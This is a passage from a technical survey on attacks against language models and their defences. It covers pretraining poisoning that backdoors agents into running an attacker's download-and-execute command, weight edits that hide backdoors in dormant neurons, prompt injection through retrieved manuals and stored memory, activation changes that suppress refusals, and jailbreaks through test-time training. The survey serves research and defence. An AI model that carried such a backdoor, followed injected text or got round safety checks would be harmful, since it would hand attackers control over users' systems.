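The attacker picks the trigger before training and then looks for a poisoned dataset D′ that makes this number large:

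harm(D′) = average over (x, y) of loss(A(θ₀, D′), x + trigger, y)

As before, A is the training procedure, θ₀ is the starting model, and y is the output the company intends for input x. Here the attacker chooses the input in advance and changes the model so that the input works, which is the reverse of searching for a jailbreak.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, followed both stages from beginning to end. An earlier study, *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025), had poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of chat models with up to 7 billion parameters, and three of its four attacks still had a measurable effect after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The newer study tested whether poisoning could also make an agent run a command that downloads and executes a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time,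 so one memorised command gives lasting control over whatever the agent has permission to access.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They assumed an attacker who could only add documents to the web. All later training used clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program can check.

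The experiments used two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the name "anthropic", which might turn up in a user's own request. Some of the poisoned documents were sample conversations in which an assistant issued the command. Others were ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact.

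The table gives success rates for the prose documents after all the training. The researchers drew 32 responses for each of about 1,000 prompts. The main measure counts a prompt as a success if any of its 32 responses contained the command.

| Model | File path, any of 32 | File path, single response | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
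| 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The study's summary reports an attack success rate of roughly 92% for the 4B model, but the attack succeeds only about half the time when a user's request contains the trigger once. The researchers defend the higher figure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That argument is reasonable when the trigger keeps recurring, but less so when it appears in a single request.

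The success rate for a single response also doesn't determine the rate over 32 tries. If every prompt had the same 10.9% chance per response on the 1.7B model, more than 97% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 tries, but only 51.9% did. So successes cluster on certain prompts and in certain training runs. The three runs behind that 51.9% average ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The comparison between model sizes also depends on the measure. The 4B model was about seven times as vulnerable as the 0.6B model by the 32-try rate and roughly 70 times as vulnerable by the single-response rate.

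Success here means that the response contained the command; no test machine ran it. A language model reviewed a sample of these responses for the file-path trigger and classified 98.5% of the commands as ones that would have worked as written.

Poison written as sample conversations was much less effective than poison written as prose, with a headline rate of only 3.2% for the 4B model and the file-path trigger. The researchers suggest that clean chat training overwrites a learned pattern of replies but does not correct a false fact. Clean training even made the backdoor more usable. The share of the 4B model's single responses that contained the command rose from 3.8% straight after pretraining to 48.7% after supervised fine-tuning, probably because the base model had not yet learned the chat format. Someone who tested only the base model would have badly underestimated the danger.

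Two control experiments help to classify backdoors. Models trained without poison never issued the command, even when the trigger was present, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of responses when the trigger was absent. The harm therefore requires both poisoned training and the trigger. The trigger, a file path, is ordinary text, and an input filter that blocked it would interfere with legitimate work. Because the malicious part is in the weights, a backdoor is mainly a failure of poisoning robustness, even though it takes an input to reveal it.

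### A checkpoint that arrives poisoned

The appliance company could check all 5,000 of its examples and still end up with a backdoored assistant, because the model it downloaded might already contain a backdoor. Such an attack changes θ₀ but not D in the expression A(θ₀, D).

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) showed how small such a change can be. Its method, Lazarus, edits a released checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) and needs no poisoned data. Some of a model's neurons, the small units that contribute to its internal calculations, are dormant, meaning that silencing them barely alters the model's predictions. Lazarus rewrites a few dormant neurons so that they stay inactive on ordinary text but make the model output an attacker's command when the trigger appears. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the core idea in February 2026, and researchers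 at Microsoft developed and tested it over the following months.

Editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work, made it produce the command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the harmless ones. The researchers fitted this edit on 23 example sessions. The attack was less reliable on Qwen3.6-27B, one of two larger models they call equally vulnerable. On that model, an edit fitted on 23 sessions worked 51.0% of the time, and one fitted on about 2,400 sessions worked 83.7% of the time.

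Fendley and colleagues' term "model poisoning" fits this attack better than poisoning robustness or tamper resistance. The attack doesn't fit under poisoning robustness because there may be no training for anyone to poison, or under tamper resistance because the attacker wants somebody else to run the altered model. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints together, as two ways of making coding agents run malicious code. This grouping makes sense from the victim's perspective, since in either case the victim has a model with bad weights and a prompt that looks clean.

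The defences differ, however, because a company can look for poisoned records in its data but has to examine the weights to find an edited checkpoint. A detector that an AI agent built for Zeng and colleagues caught 91.4% of edited checkpoints without access to the originals, but wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. If a public site had 1,000 checkpoints and one of them had such an edit, scanning them all would raise about 98 alarms, at most one of them genuine.

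Comparing a checkpoint with the original works better, because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while Lazarus changes a few by a lot. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that reliable detection requires this comparison and that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the backdoor technique.

### Hostile text in documents, memory and prompts

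Suppose the support assistant looks up repair manuals before it answers, and an outsider has added malicious instructions to one of them. When the assistant retrieves that manual, the instructions enter the model's input without the customer's knowledge. Zeng and colleagues classify this as prompt injection, as does the NIST taxonomy. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* instead lists attacks on an agent's memory or document collection under post-training data poisoning.

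Both descriptions are partly right. The outsider has poisoned a collection of data, and the text may do harm for as long as it stays there. But the text does not change the model's weights. Every harmful answer comes from those fixed weights processing a bad input, which is what the formula for robust loss describes. Here, the permitted set P(x) contains the inputs in which the attacker has written some of the retrieved passages.

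Attacks on stored memory are harder to classify as training or use by how long their effects last. Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations. Microsoft calls it "AI memory poisoning" when someone injects unauthorised instructions or false facts into those notes, which the assistant then treats as the user's own preferences. One hostile message can therefore affect conversations long after it has disappeared from view, much as a poisoned training record can. But deleting the note restores the assistant, because its weights never changed. If a model has been fine-tuned on a poisoned record, the company has to remove the adapter or train again, because deleting the record doesn't change the finished model.

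Examples in the prompt can look like training too. A user might fill a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant agrees to harmful requests, then add a new request in the hope that the model will continue the pattern. Models can learn a task from such examples, an ability known as in-context learning. Despite the name, in-context learning does not update the model's weights, so the attack is an adversarial input and the next conversation starts from the same model.

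As with Tay, any of these texts can still become poisoned training data if the company later trains on its assistant's conversations. Input filtering would then catch the attack when the assistant receives the text, and filtering the training data would catch it before training.

### Changing activations while the model runs

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes for an input. Someone who runs the model can alter them directly. For example, they can add a fixed vector to the output of one layer to make refusals less likely. This doesn't change the stored weights, so the effect ends when the operator stops adding the vector.

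That seems to make it a test-time attack, but the distinction is thin. Take a layer that computes Wx + b, where W and b are weights and x is what the layer receives. With the added vector, the result is

(Wx + b) + v = Wx + (b + v)

The operator would get the same output by saving b + v as the new weights, so whether the attack changes the weights depends on where the operator stores v. An intervention that varies with the input might have no such simple equivalent.

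It is more useful here to ask who can carry out the attack. A customer who types into the support assistant cannot change its activations, but anyone who has downloaded open weights can. TamperBench accordingly includes one activation attack among its nine attacks, alongside the fine-tuning attacks. A developer worried about activation changes faces the same attacker as one worried about hostile fine-tuning, and has no more opportunity to intervene after release.

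### Models that train on their input

Classifying attacks by when they occur assumes that training ends before use begins. Test-time training violates this assumption because the model updates its weights with a few gradient steps on the input it has just received, or on related examples, before answering. Developers use this to improve results on long texts and difficult reasoning problems.

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski tested the risks of test-time training in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (May 2026). They used 50 harmful requests and seven open models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and restored the original weights after each use. In the first of three versions, the model trained only on the request itself. In the second, the attacker supplied five hostile examples of other requests. In the third, the attacker supplied the opening of a compliant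 answer for the model to train on. An attack counted as successful on a request if any of ten responses was harmful.

Training only on the request raised the average attack success rate under LoRA from 4% to 17%, though the two largest models hardly changed. This training included no harmful answers, so the rise resembles the accidental loss of refusals in ordinary fine-tuning. Hostile examples raised the average to 95%, and the supplied opening raised it to 93%. Size gave much less protection in these two cases, and Llama 3 70B reached 94% after training on hostile examples.

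Such brief, narrow training can also make a model produce gibberish or merely repeat the training text. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 such responses, and their usual judge marked every one as unsafe, so they added a second check and counted only coherent answers as successes. Without that check, attack success rates would have been up to 13 percentage points too high.

No provider offered test-time training as a service, so Antonelli and colleagues tested a commercial setting through Tinker, the fine-tuning service described earlier. After ten steps on hostile examples, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open model gave at least one harmful response to every request, and such an attack cost less than two dollars. A customer who chooses the examples and orders gradient steps on them is doing what the hostile customer in the previous section did, on a very small budget. The provider discards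 the weights afterwards, but the attacker already has the harmful answer. The versions with supplied training text are therefore tests of tamper resistance, even though they happen while the model is in use.

A service that learns from ordinary messages is harder to classify. In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied a chat service that updates a small adapter after each user message and keeps it until the session ends. The user supplies no answers for the model to imitate and has no access to the training settings. For each of 100 harmful goals, the attacker sent 12 messages that began harmlessly and gradually approached the goal. The model trained on the first 11 but not on the last, which asked for the harmful content.

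Gradual escalation can jailbreak a model even when its weights are fixed, so Feng and colleagues ran each sequence twice, once with weight updates and once without. The table gives the success rate of the final request.

| Model | One response, no updates → updates | Any of ten, no updates → updates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 72% | 67% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% → 63% | 69% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% → 31% | 20% → 51% |
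| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% → 23% | 19% → 43% |

When the model gave one response, the attack worked on average 34% of the time with fixed weights and 47% with updates. Most of its success therefore came from the conversation, and 13 percentage points came from updating the weights. Those 13 points include an indirect effect, because a model whose weights change also writes different replies, which become part of the conversation.

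The increase depended on the text the model learned from. Feng and colleagues repeated the sessions but replaced the attacker's messages in the adapter's training data with harmless questions on the same topic, harmful questions on another topic, or unrelated instructions. Each substitution removed most of the increase, so the updates did little damage unless the text was both harmful and on the same topic.

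The defences they tried reflect the attack's mix of training and use. A filter that reads incoming messages flagged every sequence before the final request. A detector that looks for signs of harmful learning missed every successful attack on Qwen3-8B. Antonelli and colleagues, who designed this detector, had found that it caught all the test requests with hostile examples and raised false alarms on at most 2% of harmless ones.

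### Comparing with the weights the model should have had

How long an attack's effect lasts is the least reliable guide to whether it belongs to training or use. A hostile note in a model's saved memory can persist for months without changing the weights, while test-time training can change the weights for a single answer. Knowing who supplied the material helps a company choose a defence, but it doesn't separate training from use either. Users write both jailbreaks and the messages a model learns from during a session, and outsiders tamper with both training records and the manuals a model consults during use.

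The best way to sort these attacks is by whether they change the weights, which an experiment can determine in many cases. The tester gives the same input to a copy of the model with the weights it would have had without the attacker. The weakness is in test-time robustness if the harmful behaviour remains, and in training-time robustness if it disappears. By this test, a backdoor belongs to training because the trigger had no effect on the clean models, and a hostile memory belongs to use because any copy of the model would read the same note.

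Sessions in which the model learns from messages still belong partly to training and partly to use, since about 34 of the 47 percentage points remained when the weights were held fixed. Changes to activations also belong to both, because an operator can often save the same change as weights. The edited checkpoint involves the weights, but it needs its own category alongside poisoning robustness and tamper resistance.

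| Case | Weights changed? | Outlasts the input? | Who supplies the hostile material? | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from poisoned data | Yes | Yes | Outsider; the victim may supply the trigger | Training-time (poisoning) |
| Poisoned checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Anyone able to alter the weights before release or download | Training-time (model poisoning) |
| Hostile retrieved document | No | While it stays in the collection | Outsider | Test-time |
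| Hostile stored memory | No | Until someone deletes it | Outsider | Test-time, with a lasting effect |
| Hostile examples in the prompt | No | No | User | Test-time |
| Altered activations | Depends on where the change is stored | While the operator applies it | Whoever runs the model | Mixed, closest to tampering |
| Test-time training on hostile examples | Yes, briefly | No, if the weights are reset | User | Training-time (tampering) |
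| Chat session that learns from messages | Yes | Until the session ends | User | Mixed |

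## The argument that findings about test-time attacks do not carry over to poisoning

Testing a model with hostile prompts is cheaper than testing it with poisoned data, so the appliance company might hope that one set of results will do for both. If a model resists jailbreaks, perhaps it also resists bad records among its 5,000 examples. The argument against relying on this has five premises:

1. The attacks change different objects. A hostile user changes an input, while a poisoner changes the function that the model learns.
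2. The attackers' budgets have no common unit.
3. One poisoned record can affect every later output, whereas a hostile input affects only its own.
4. The search for an attack differs in cost, because each poisoning trial needs a training run.
5. Defences and trends found for one kind of attack therefore need fresh evidence before anyone applies them to the other.

Premise 5 is really the conclusion, and how much it can claim depends on how well the other four hold up.

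### A line fitted to 100 points

Both kinds of attack are easy to calculate for a model with a single weight, y = wx. Least squares chooses the w that minimises the sum of (y − wx)² over the training points, which gives

w = (sum of xy) / (sum of x²)

With 100 training points, all at (1, 1), w is 100/100 = 1. If a hostile user moves one test input from 1 to 1.1, the prediction for that input rises by 0.1 and all other predictions stay the same.

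Now suppose an outsider adds one record, (10, −10), to the training data. The weight becomes (100 − 100)/(100 + 100) = 0, and the model predicts 0 for every input. The bad record cancels out 100 good ones because it lies ten times as far from zero, and in least squares a record's influence grows with the square of that distance.

A ridge penalty discourages large weights by adding λw² to the sum that training minimises. The weight is then

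w = (sum of xy) / (sum of x² + λ)

| | No penalty | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| w from clean data | 1 | 0.5 |
| Change in one prediction when its input moves by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| w after adding (1, −1) | 0.980 | 0.493 |
| w after adding (10, −10) | 0 | 0 |

The penalty halves the model's sensitivity to a changed input, but the large record still brings w to zero, as it would for any λ. The record moves the penalised model's predictions half as far as the unpenalised model's, but only because they were already halfway to zero. At x = 1, where the right answer is 1, both poisoned models predict 0.

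The example favours the poisoner because the test input moves by only 0.1, while the bad record lies far outside the rest of the data. If the company rejected records with any value above 1 or below −1, the outsider would need 100 copies of (1, −1) to bring w to zero. This check would make poisoning much harder without changing the model's sensitivity to test inputs.

### One framework for both attacks

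An input and a learned function are plainly different things, but the difference may not matter if the same mathematics governs both. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, write attacks on image classifiers as a single problem:

min over θ in F(δ) of { average over x of [ min over x′ in F(ε, x) of loss(θ, x′, t) ] }

Here t is the label the attacker wants, ε limits the change to each input, and δ limits how far the altered model's predictions on other inputs may differ from the original's. With δ = 0 the attacker can only change inputs, and with ε = 0 the attacker can only change the model. A backdoor attack changes both, making the same change, called the trigger, to every input.

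Pang and colleagues also found that an attacker can trade changes to the input for changes to the model. In a test on traffic signs, the attacker changed the input 5% as much as an attack on the input alone would have needed, which cut the side effects of altering the model by more than 48%.

The framework lets the attacker choose the model's weights directly, within the limit δ. Someone who supplies training records can reach only the weights that the company's training produces from them. Suppose the company fits its line by taking the median of y/x instead of by least squares. On the clean data, both methods give w = 1, so the finished models are identical and respond the same way to any hostile input. But the record (10, −10) moves the least-squares weight to 0 and leaves the median at 1. So a finished model's test-time robustness cannot, on its own, determine how robust its training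 was to poisoning.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, give a stronger reason to expect findings to carry over. Their algorithm changes either a test input or a training record step by step, in the direction that most increases the attacker's objective. They argue that both attacks do more damage where this objective has a steep gradient, and that regularisation, such as a ridge penalty, makes the gradient smaller. They report that experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces confirmed the analysis for both attacks. If they are right, one defence can reduce vulnerability to both attacks.

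The least-squares example partly supports them. The penalty reduces the effect of the small bad record (1, −1) on w from 0.020 to 0.007. But their analysis approximates the loss by a straight line, which is most accurate for small changes, and (10, −10) is a large one.

The two gradients are also different quantities. A tester can compute the gradient for a test input from the finished model alone. The gradient for a training record also depends on how the fitted weights respond to that record, which in turn depends on the training procedure and the other data. A model with small gradients for test inputs may often have small ones for training records too, but this needs to be checked. Demontis and colleagues studied poisoning meant to raise a classifier's overall error rate, so their result may not hold for backdoors.

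### Budgets in tokens and budgets in records

Token counts can't be compared directly between jailbreaks and poisoning, because a jailbreaker has to add the tokens again for every attack, while a poisoner supplies the documents once. A jailbreak might add 20 tokens to a prompt, and the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments contained about 420,000, but this doesn't mean that models are 21,000 times as robust to poisoning.

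Even attacks on training can be hard to compare with one another, because they may be measured in different units. Fendley and colleagues define the efficiency of a poisoning attack as the relationship between how much data the attacker poisons and how well the attack works. For model poisoning, they suggest counting poisoned update steps instead, but warn that the two counts may not be comparable.

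Both test-time attackers and poisoners spend money and computation, but these measure only the preparation of an attack, not the access it requires. An outsider whose support chats end up in the company's training data can add poisoned records for almost nothing each, while an outsider with no such route can't add any, however much computation they have. The company, not the attacker, also pays for the training run that turns the poison into a backdoor.

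Pang and colleagues measure one attack by the size of its input change and the other by its damage to other predictions. They put both on a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing each measurement by the amount that attack would need on its own. The scale is useful for studying combined attacks on one model, but an input change of 0.2 is not equivalent to damage of 0.2, and the reference points differ from model to model.

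Even without a common unit, however, a tester can find out whether the models that best resist jailbreaks also best resist poisoning by comparing two rankings, each in its own unit. Premise 2 rules out claims such as "this model is twice as robust to prompts as to poison", but it gives no reason to think the rankings would differ.

### How many outputs an attack can reach

A hostile user can sometimes use the same hand-written template for many requests. An attacker may also look for a universal adversarial string, which works when added to many different inputs. Pang and colleagues similarly describe a backdoor trigger as a universal perturbation.

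But a universal string affects only the inputs that contain it. A customer who asks why a dishwasher is leaking still gets the usual answer, no matter how many such strings a hostile user has found. An outsider can get the string into other customers' inputs by planting it in a repair manual that the assistant retrieves, but the company can then remove the string without retraining the model.

Poison may affect very few outputs. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested poison designed to change a model's answers only on chosen tasks. With ten poisoned examples, or 1% of the training set, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across 12 models. For 11 of the models, the most effective version succeeded more than 70% of the time. The behaviour appeared on other tasks only 0.47% of the time on average, and scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the original model's.

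Poisoning that affects "every later output" is therefore the extreme case, and most poisoners would avoid it because general damage is easy to notice. Narrow poison can still harm people who have never received any text from the attacker. If the trigger is a type of task, anyone who asks for that task can set it off, whereas someone has to put a universal string in each input. This difference mostly disappears when the trigger is a rare string, which also has to be put in each input. The poisoner still chose the string and had the model trained to respond to it, while the jailbreaker had to find one that already worked.

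The least-squares example also overstates the influence of a single record. The language-model backdoors described earlier required between about ten and about a thousand poisoned examples, and 100 documents were too few in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. A weaker, safer version of premise 3 for language models is that a small set of poisoned records can change the outputs for inputs that the attacker never touches.

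### What a search costs

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes the standard way to craft poisoned data as a loop in which the attacker trains a model on the current version, uses that model to improve the poison, and trains again.

Suppose the company's 5,000 examples average 300 tokens, or 1.5 million in total. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. If each prompt and its answer total 500 tokens, one pass through the examples takes as much computation as trying 9,000 prompts. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned open models on 5,000 examples for five passes. Each run took three to nine hours on up to four graphics processors, so 100 trials in a row would take 12 to 38 days.

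A thorough search for a single jailbreak can also take a lot of computation. If GCG runs for 500 steps and tests 500 strings of 100 tokens at each step, it uses as much computation as five or six passes through the company's data. Premise 4 is therefore true of a single trial but not necessarily of a whole search.

GCG uses gradients to decide which strings to try. To choose training records the same way, a poisoner would need a gradient that shows how the trained model changes as the poison changes. *Witches' Brew* (2020) calls this direct approach intractable for deep networks, because the calculation has to go back through the entire training run.

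Another method treats the trained weights as an exact minimum of the loss and inverts the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) notes that inversion time grows with the cube of the number of weights and memory with the square. The table would have about 4.3 billion entries for the 65,536 weights in the LoRA example and 6.4 × 10¹⁹ for all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model.

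Nested optimisation is also NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) notes that this holds even when the outer problem is linear and the inner one quadratic. But worst-case difficulty doesn't distinguish poisoning from jailbreaking, since nobody can check all 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token jailbreak strings either.

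Attackers do not always need the exact solution. For linear classifiers, *The Hammer and the Nut* (2021) reports a method that avoids nested optimisation and does comparable damage in much less time. In its timing tests, however, poison made up 20% of the training set, a share few outsiders could achieve.

For deep networks, *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) made the gradient through training practical to compute for an image classifier, although every step of the search still trained a new model. Changing 1,000 of the 40,000 training images cut the classifier's accuracy from 92.4% to 78%. The strongest earlier attack, under the same limits, cut it by less than one percentage point, so a test using only that attack would have made the classifier seem almost immune to poisoning.

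The search used a modified training procedure with smoother behaviour, but the same poisoned images also reduced accuracy under ordinary training, from 92.8% to 82.6%. This suggests that an attacker can search using a convenient substitute for the training procedure they want to attack. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* proposes small proxy models as one way to reduce the computation further.

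A proxy can mislead, though, if the real model learns differently. In the experiments on answering in German, changing the optimiser eliminated one model's backdoor. A tester who uses a proxy to find promising poison still has to train the real model to know what the poison does.

Influence functions promise to avoid retraining altogether. They estimate how the weights would change if one training example counted slightly more. For the line fitted to 100 points, the estimate is

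change in w ≈ −(slope of the new record's loss) / (curvature of the total loss)

both measured at w = 1. For the small record (1, −1), this gives −4/200 = −0.02, almost exactly the true change. For (10, −10), it gives −400/200 = −2, which would bring w to −1, but the true weight is 0. The estimate is accurate for a record that hardly matters and wrong by a factor of two for the one that ruins the model.

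Experiments on larger models show a similar weakness. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used influence estimates to make small edits to 100 of 45,000 training images. The edits raised the probability of the target label in all 2,000 trials. When they tried to make an 8-million-parameter language model prefer one animal's name to another's, probabilities usually moved in the intended direction, but the ranking of words changed at only 0.1% of positions on average. In the image experiments, the effect transferred weakly to a different type of network and faded with longer retraining.

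Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested influence estimates on four language models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. To change how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions, they used the estimates to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight did not reliably have the predicted effect. Rewriting the answers in those examples did change the models' behaviour, more than rewriting the answers in randomly chosen examples.

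This helps a poisoner who can alter existing records, because influence estimates can narrow down which ones to alter. But the estimates are much less reliable as a substitute for training a model on the altered data. Defenders also have trouble using them. *Delta-Influence* reports that leading influence methods often fail to trace a poisoned model's behaviour back to the records responsible.

Not every poisoning attack needs a search that takes a lot of computation. Souly and colleagues wrote their poisoned documents to a fixed recipe, and an attacker who has a recipe that works can skip the search. The search is mainly a burden for testers who want to know the worst case. For hostile inputs, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that attack success rises smoothly with the attacker's computation, so a tester can estimate how well an attack would work with more computation.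 Measuring a similar curve for poisoning would take many fine-tuning runs.

Published success rates may also overstate how often some outsiders would succeed. Fendley and colleagues note that many studies of data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can test the attack beforehand. An outsider without that knowledge has to choose the poisoned records before the company trains the model, whereas a hostile user can revise a prompt after every refusal.

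### Evidence that would refute premise 5

Findings about test-time attacks do not necessarily carry over to poisoning. Least squares and the median produced the same finished model from the same clean data, but one bad record ruined only the least-squares fit. Testing the finished model cannot reveal that difference without further information about the training.

The argument does not establish that transfer fails. One remedy may still reduce the effects of attacks that work in different ways, as the ridge penalty did for both a changed input and a small bad record. Premises 1 to 4 do not predict how often this happens with language models, which has to be determined by experiment.

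A defence that works against both kinds of attack would not refute premise 5, because finding that out would require testing it against both. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), for instance, adapted adversarial training to poisoning and ran new tests. A defence that works against only one kind would also not show that transfer generally fails.

A theorem could refute premise 5 by using a model's robust loss to set a useful upper limit on the harm from poisoning. The theorem would need assumptions about the training procedure, because of the median example, and those assumptions would have to hold for how companies fine-tune models.

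Experiments could also refute the argument, if test-time results predicted poisoning results so well that new poisoning tests added almost no information. Researchers would have to test many models and defences against strong attacks of both kinds, work out the relationship between the results on some of them, and use it to predict the poisoning results for the rest. The predictions would need to beat those based on model size or ordinary accuracy alone, and to hold for new kinds of poison and new training settings. The gradients that Demontis and colleagues studied are a natural candidate for such a predictor, but the evidence comes from classifiers far smaller than today's chat models.

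## Whether defences against adversarial inputs also protect against poisoned or hostile training

Adversarial training is the obvious defence to try against both hostile inputs and poisoned data. If a backdoor trigger is one of the input changes that a model trains against, the model might learn to ignore the trigger even when the training data is poisoned. Researchers first tested this on image classifiers, mainly between 2020 and 2022, and reached opposite conclusions. Their networks were far smaller than today's chat models, but the reason for the disagreement also matters for language models.

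### Triggers that adversarial training stops

Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that adversarial training made classifiers better at withstanding hostile inputs but easier to backdoor. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), describing this result in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, say that training against small changes to each pixel strengthened the classifier's memory of the trigger.

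A year later, Manoj and Blum (2021) reported the opposite in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They stamped an X in the top left corner of some training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and labelled those images 0. With 5% of the training set poisoned, the backdoor worked 100% of the time after ordinary training, meaning that the classifier labelled any other digit with an X as a 0. After adversarial training, it worked 0% of the time. Adversarial training raised the error rate on clean test images from 1% to 3%. Even with 30% of the training set poisoned, the backdoor worked only 5% of the time after adversarial training.

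The X changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was also the largest change the adversarial training allowed. The trigger was therefore inside the permitted set P(x), which makes the poisoned data contradict the clean data. For example, adversarial training on a clean image of a 7 trains the classifier to output 7 for every permitted version of the image, including the one with an X, while a poisoned 7 trains it to output 0 for every permitted version, including the one without an X. The classifier cannot do both, and at 5% poison, clean images outnumber poisoned ones 19 to 1.

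The training errors fit this explanation. Under adversarial training, the error on the training set was 2% without poison, 7% with 5% poison and 17% with 15% poison. It rose by the share of poisoned images, as it would if the classifier learned the clean images but not the poisoned ones. Under ordinary training it stayed at 1%, because the classifier learned both. An unexpectedly high training error can therefore be a sign that the data contains poison. Manoj and Blum proved that, with enough data, a learner can always either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or detect the corruption. The proof assumes that the learner knows which triggers are possible and can find the weights that minimise the robust loss.

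They also defined memorisation capacity, the number of separate groups of unusual inputs to which a classifier could attach arbitrary labels without changing its answers on ordinary data. In their framework, a backdoor is possible only if this capacity is above zero for the triggers the attacker may use. When it is above zero, the number of poisoned examples needed does not depend on the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues later found the same pattern in language models, although the theorem covers only classifiers with two labels.

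Gao and colleagues explained much of the disagreement by varying both the trigger and the changes used in adversarial training. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One trigger was a 3×3-pixel checkerboard patch, and another was a cartoon cat blended into the whole photograph.

| Trigger | Changes trained against | Accuracy on clean images | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
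| Patch | None | 94.8% | 100% |
| Patch | Each pixel by up to 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Patch | Each pixel by up to 16/255 | about 70% | near 0% |
| Patch | Small warps of the image | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended picture | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended picture | Each pixel by up to 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

Warping did little against the blended picture, which still worked about 80% of the time. Training against pixel changes made the patch more effective at limits up to 12/255, as Weng and colleagues had found. A patch replaces a few pixels, while a limit of 12/255 lets each pixel change by less than 5% of its range. Such training may teach the classifier to ignore faint cues and rely more on strong ones, such as a high-contrast patch.

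The contradiction that protected the MNIST classifier cannot explain every row, because warping a clean photograph does not add the checkerboard patch to it. Gao and colleagues suggest that warping distorts the patch in the poisoned photographs, making it too inconsistent for the classifier to learn from. Adversarial training therefore seems to stop a trigger when the permitted changes can either add the trigger to clean examples or spoil it in poisoned ones. This rule does not obviously explain why the patch worked at 12/255 but failed at 16/255.

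A defender does not normally know what the trigger looks like, so Gao and colleagues also trained models against pixel changes and warps together. Averaged over seven triggers on CIFAR-10, the backdoor success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, but accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one trigger still worked 22.9% of the time, and accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%, a loss few companies would accept to prevent an attack that may never happen.

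Poison designed with adversarial training in mind succeeded less than 3% of the time against a defended classifier. This is only modest evidence of safety, because the same poison succeeded at most 49% of the time against a classifier with no defence.

### Poison with correct labels

An attacker can also do damage without a trigger or false labels. In a *delusive attack*, the attacker alters the training images too slightly for a person checking them to notice, and leaves their labels correct. The classifier learns to depend on the alterations and fails on normal images.

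Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, proved that adversarial training limits this damage. Suppose the attacker moves each image by at most ε, and the developer trains against changes of at least ε. Then, for any classifier,

ordinary loss on the original data ≤ robust loss on the altered data

The inequality holds because each original image lies within ε of its altered version, so the search for the worst image around the altered version also covers the original. Adversarial training makes the right-hand side small, and therefore the left-hand side too. This kind of theorem could extend a result about test-time attacks to poisoning, but only for this narrow type of poison. It does not cover false labels, and it gives no useful guarantee if the attacker may change images by more than the developer trains against.

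Adversarial training greatly reduced the damage in experiments by Tao and colleagues, who altered CIFAR-10's training images with six different attacks, limiting the changes to 8/255. Ordinary training on the clean images gave 94.6% accuracy, but on the altered images it gave between 9.4% and 61.4%, where guessing would score 10%. Adversarial training on the altered images gave between 82.8% and 86.7%. On the clean images it gave 85.2%, about nine points less than ordinary training. Adding random noise to the training images helped much less, which suggests that adversarial training's search for the worst change is essential.

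The choice of permitted changes mattered as much in another experiment as it did for triggers. Each image was a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, and either half was enough to identify the class. Ordinary classifiers used only the digit, so when the testers scrambled the digits, accuracy fell to 49.1%, no better than guessing between the two classes. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with small changes to the whole image, which gave 51.6%. Tao and colleagues instead allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph, which gave 91.2% but required knowing which half was unreliable.

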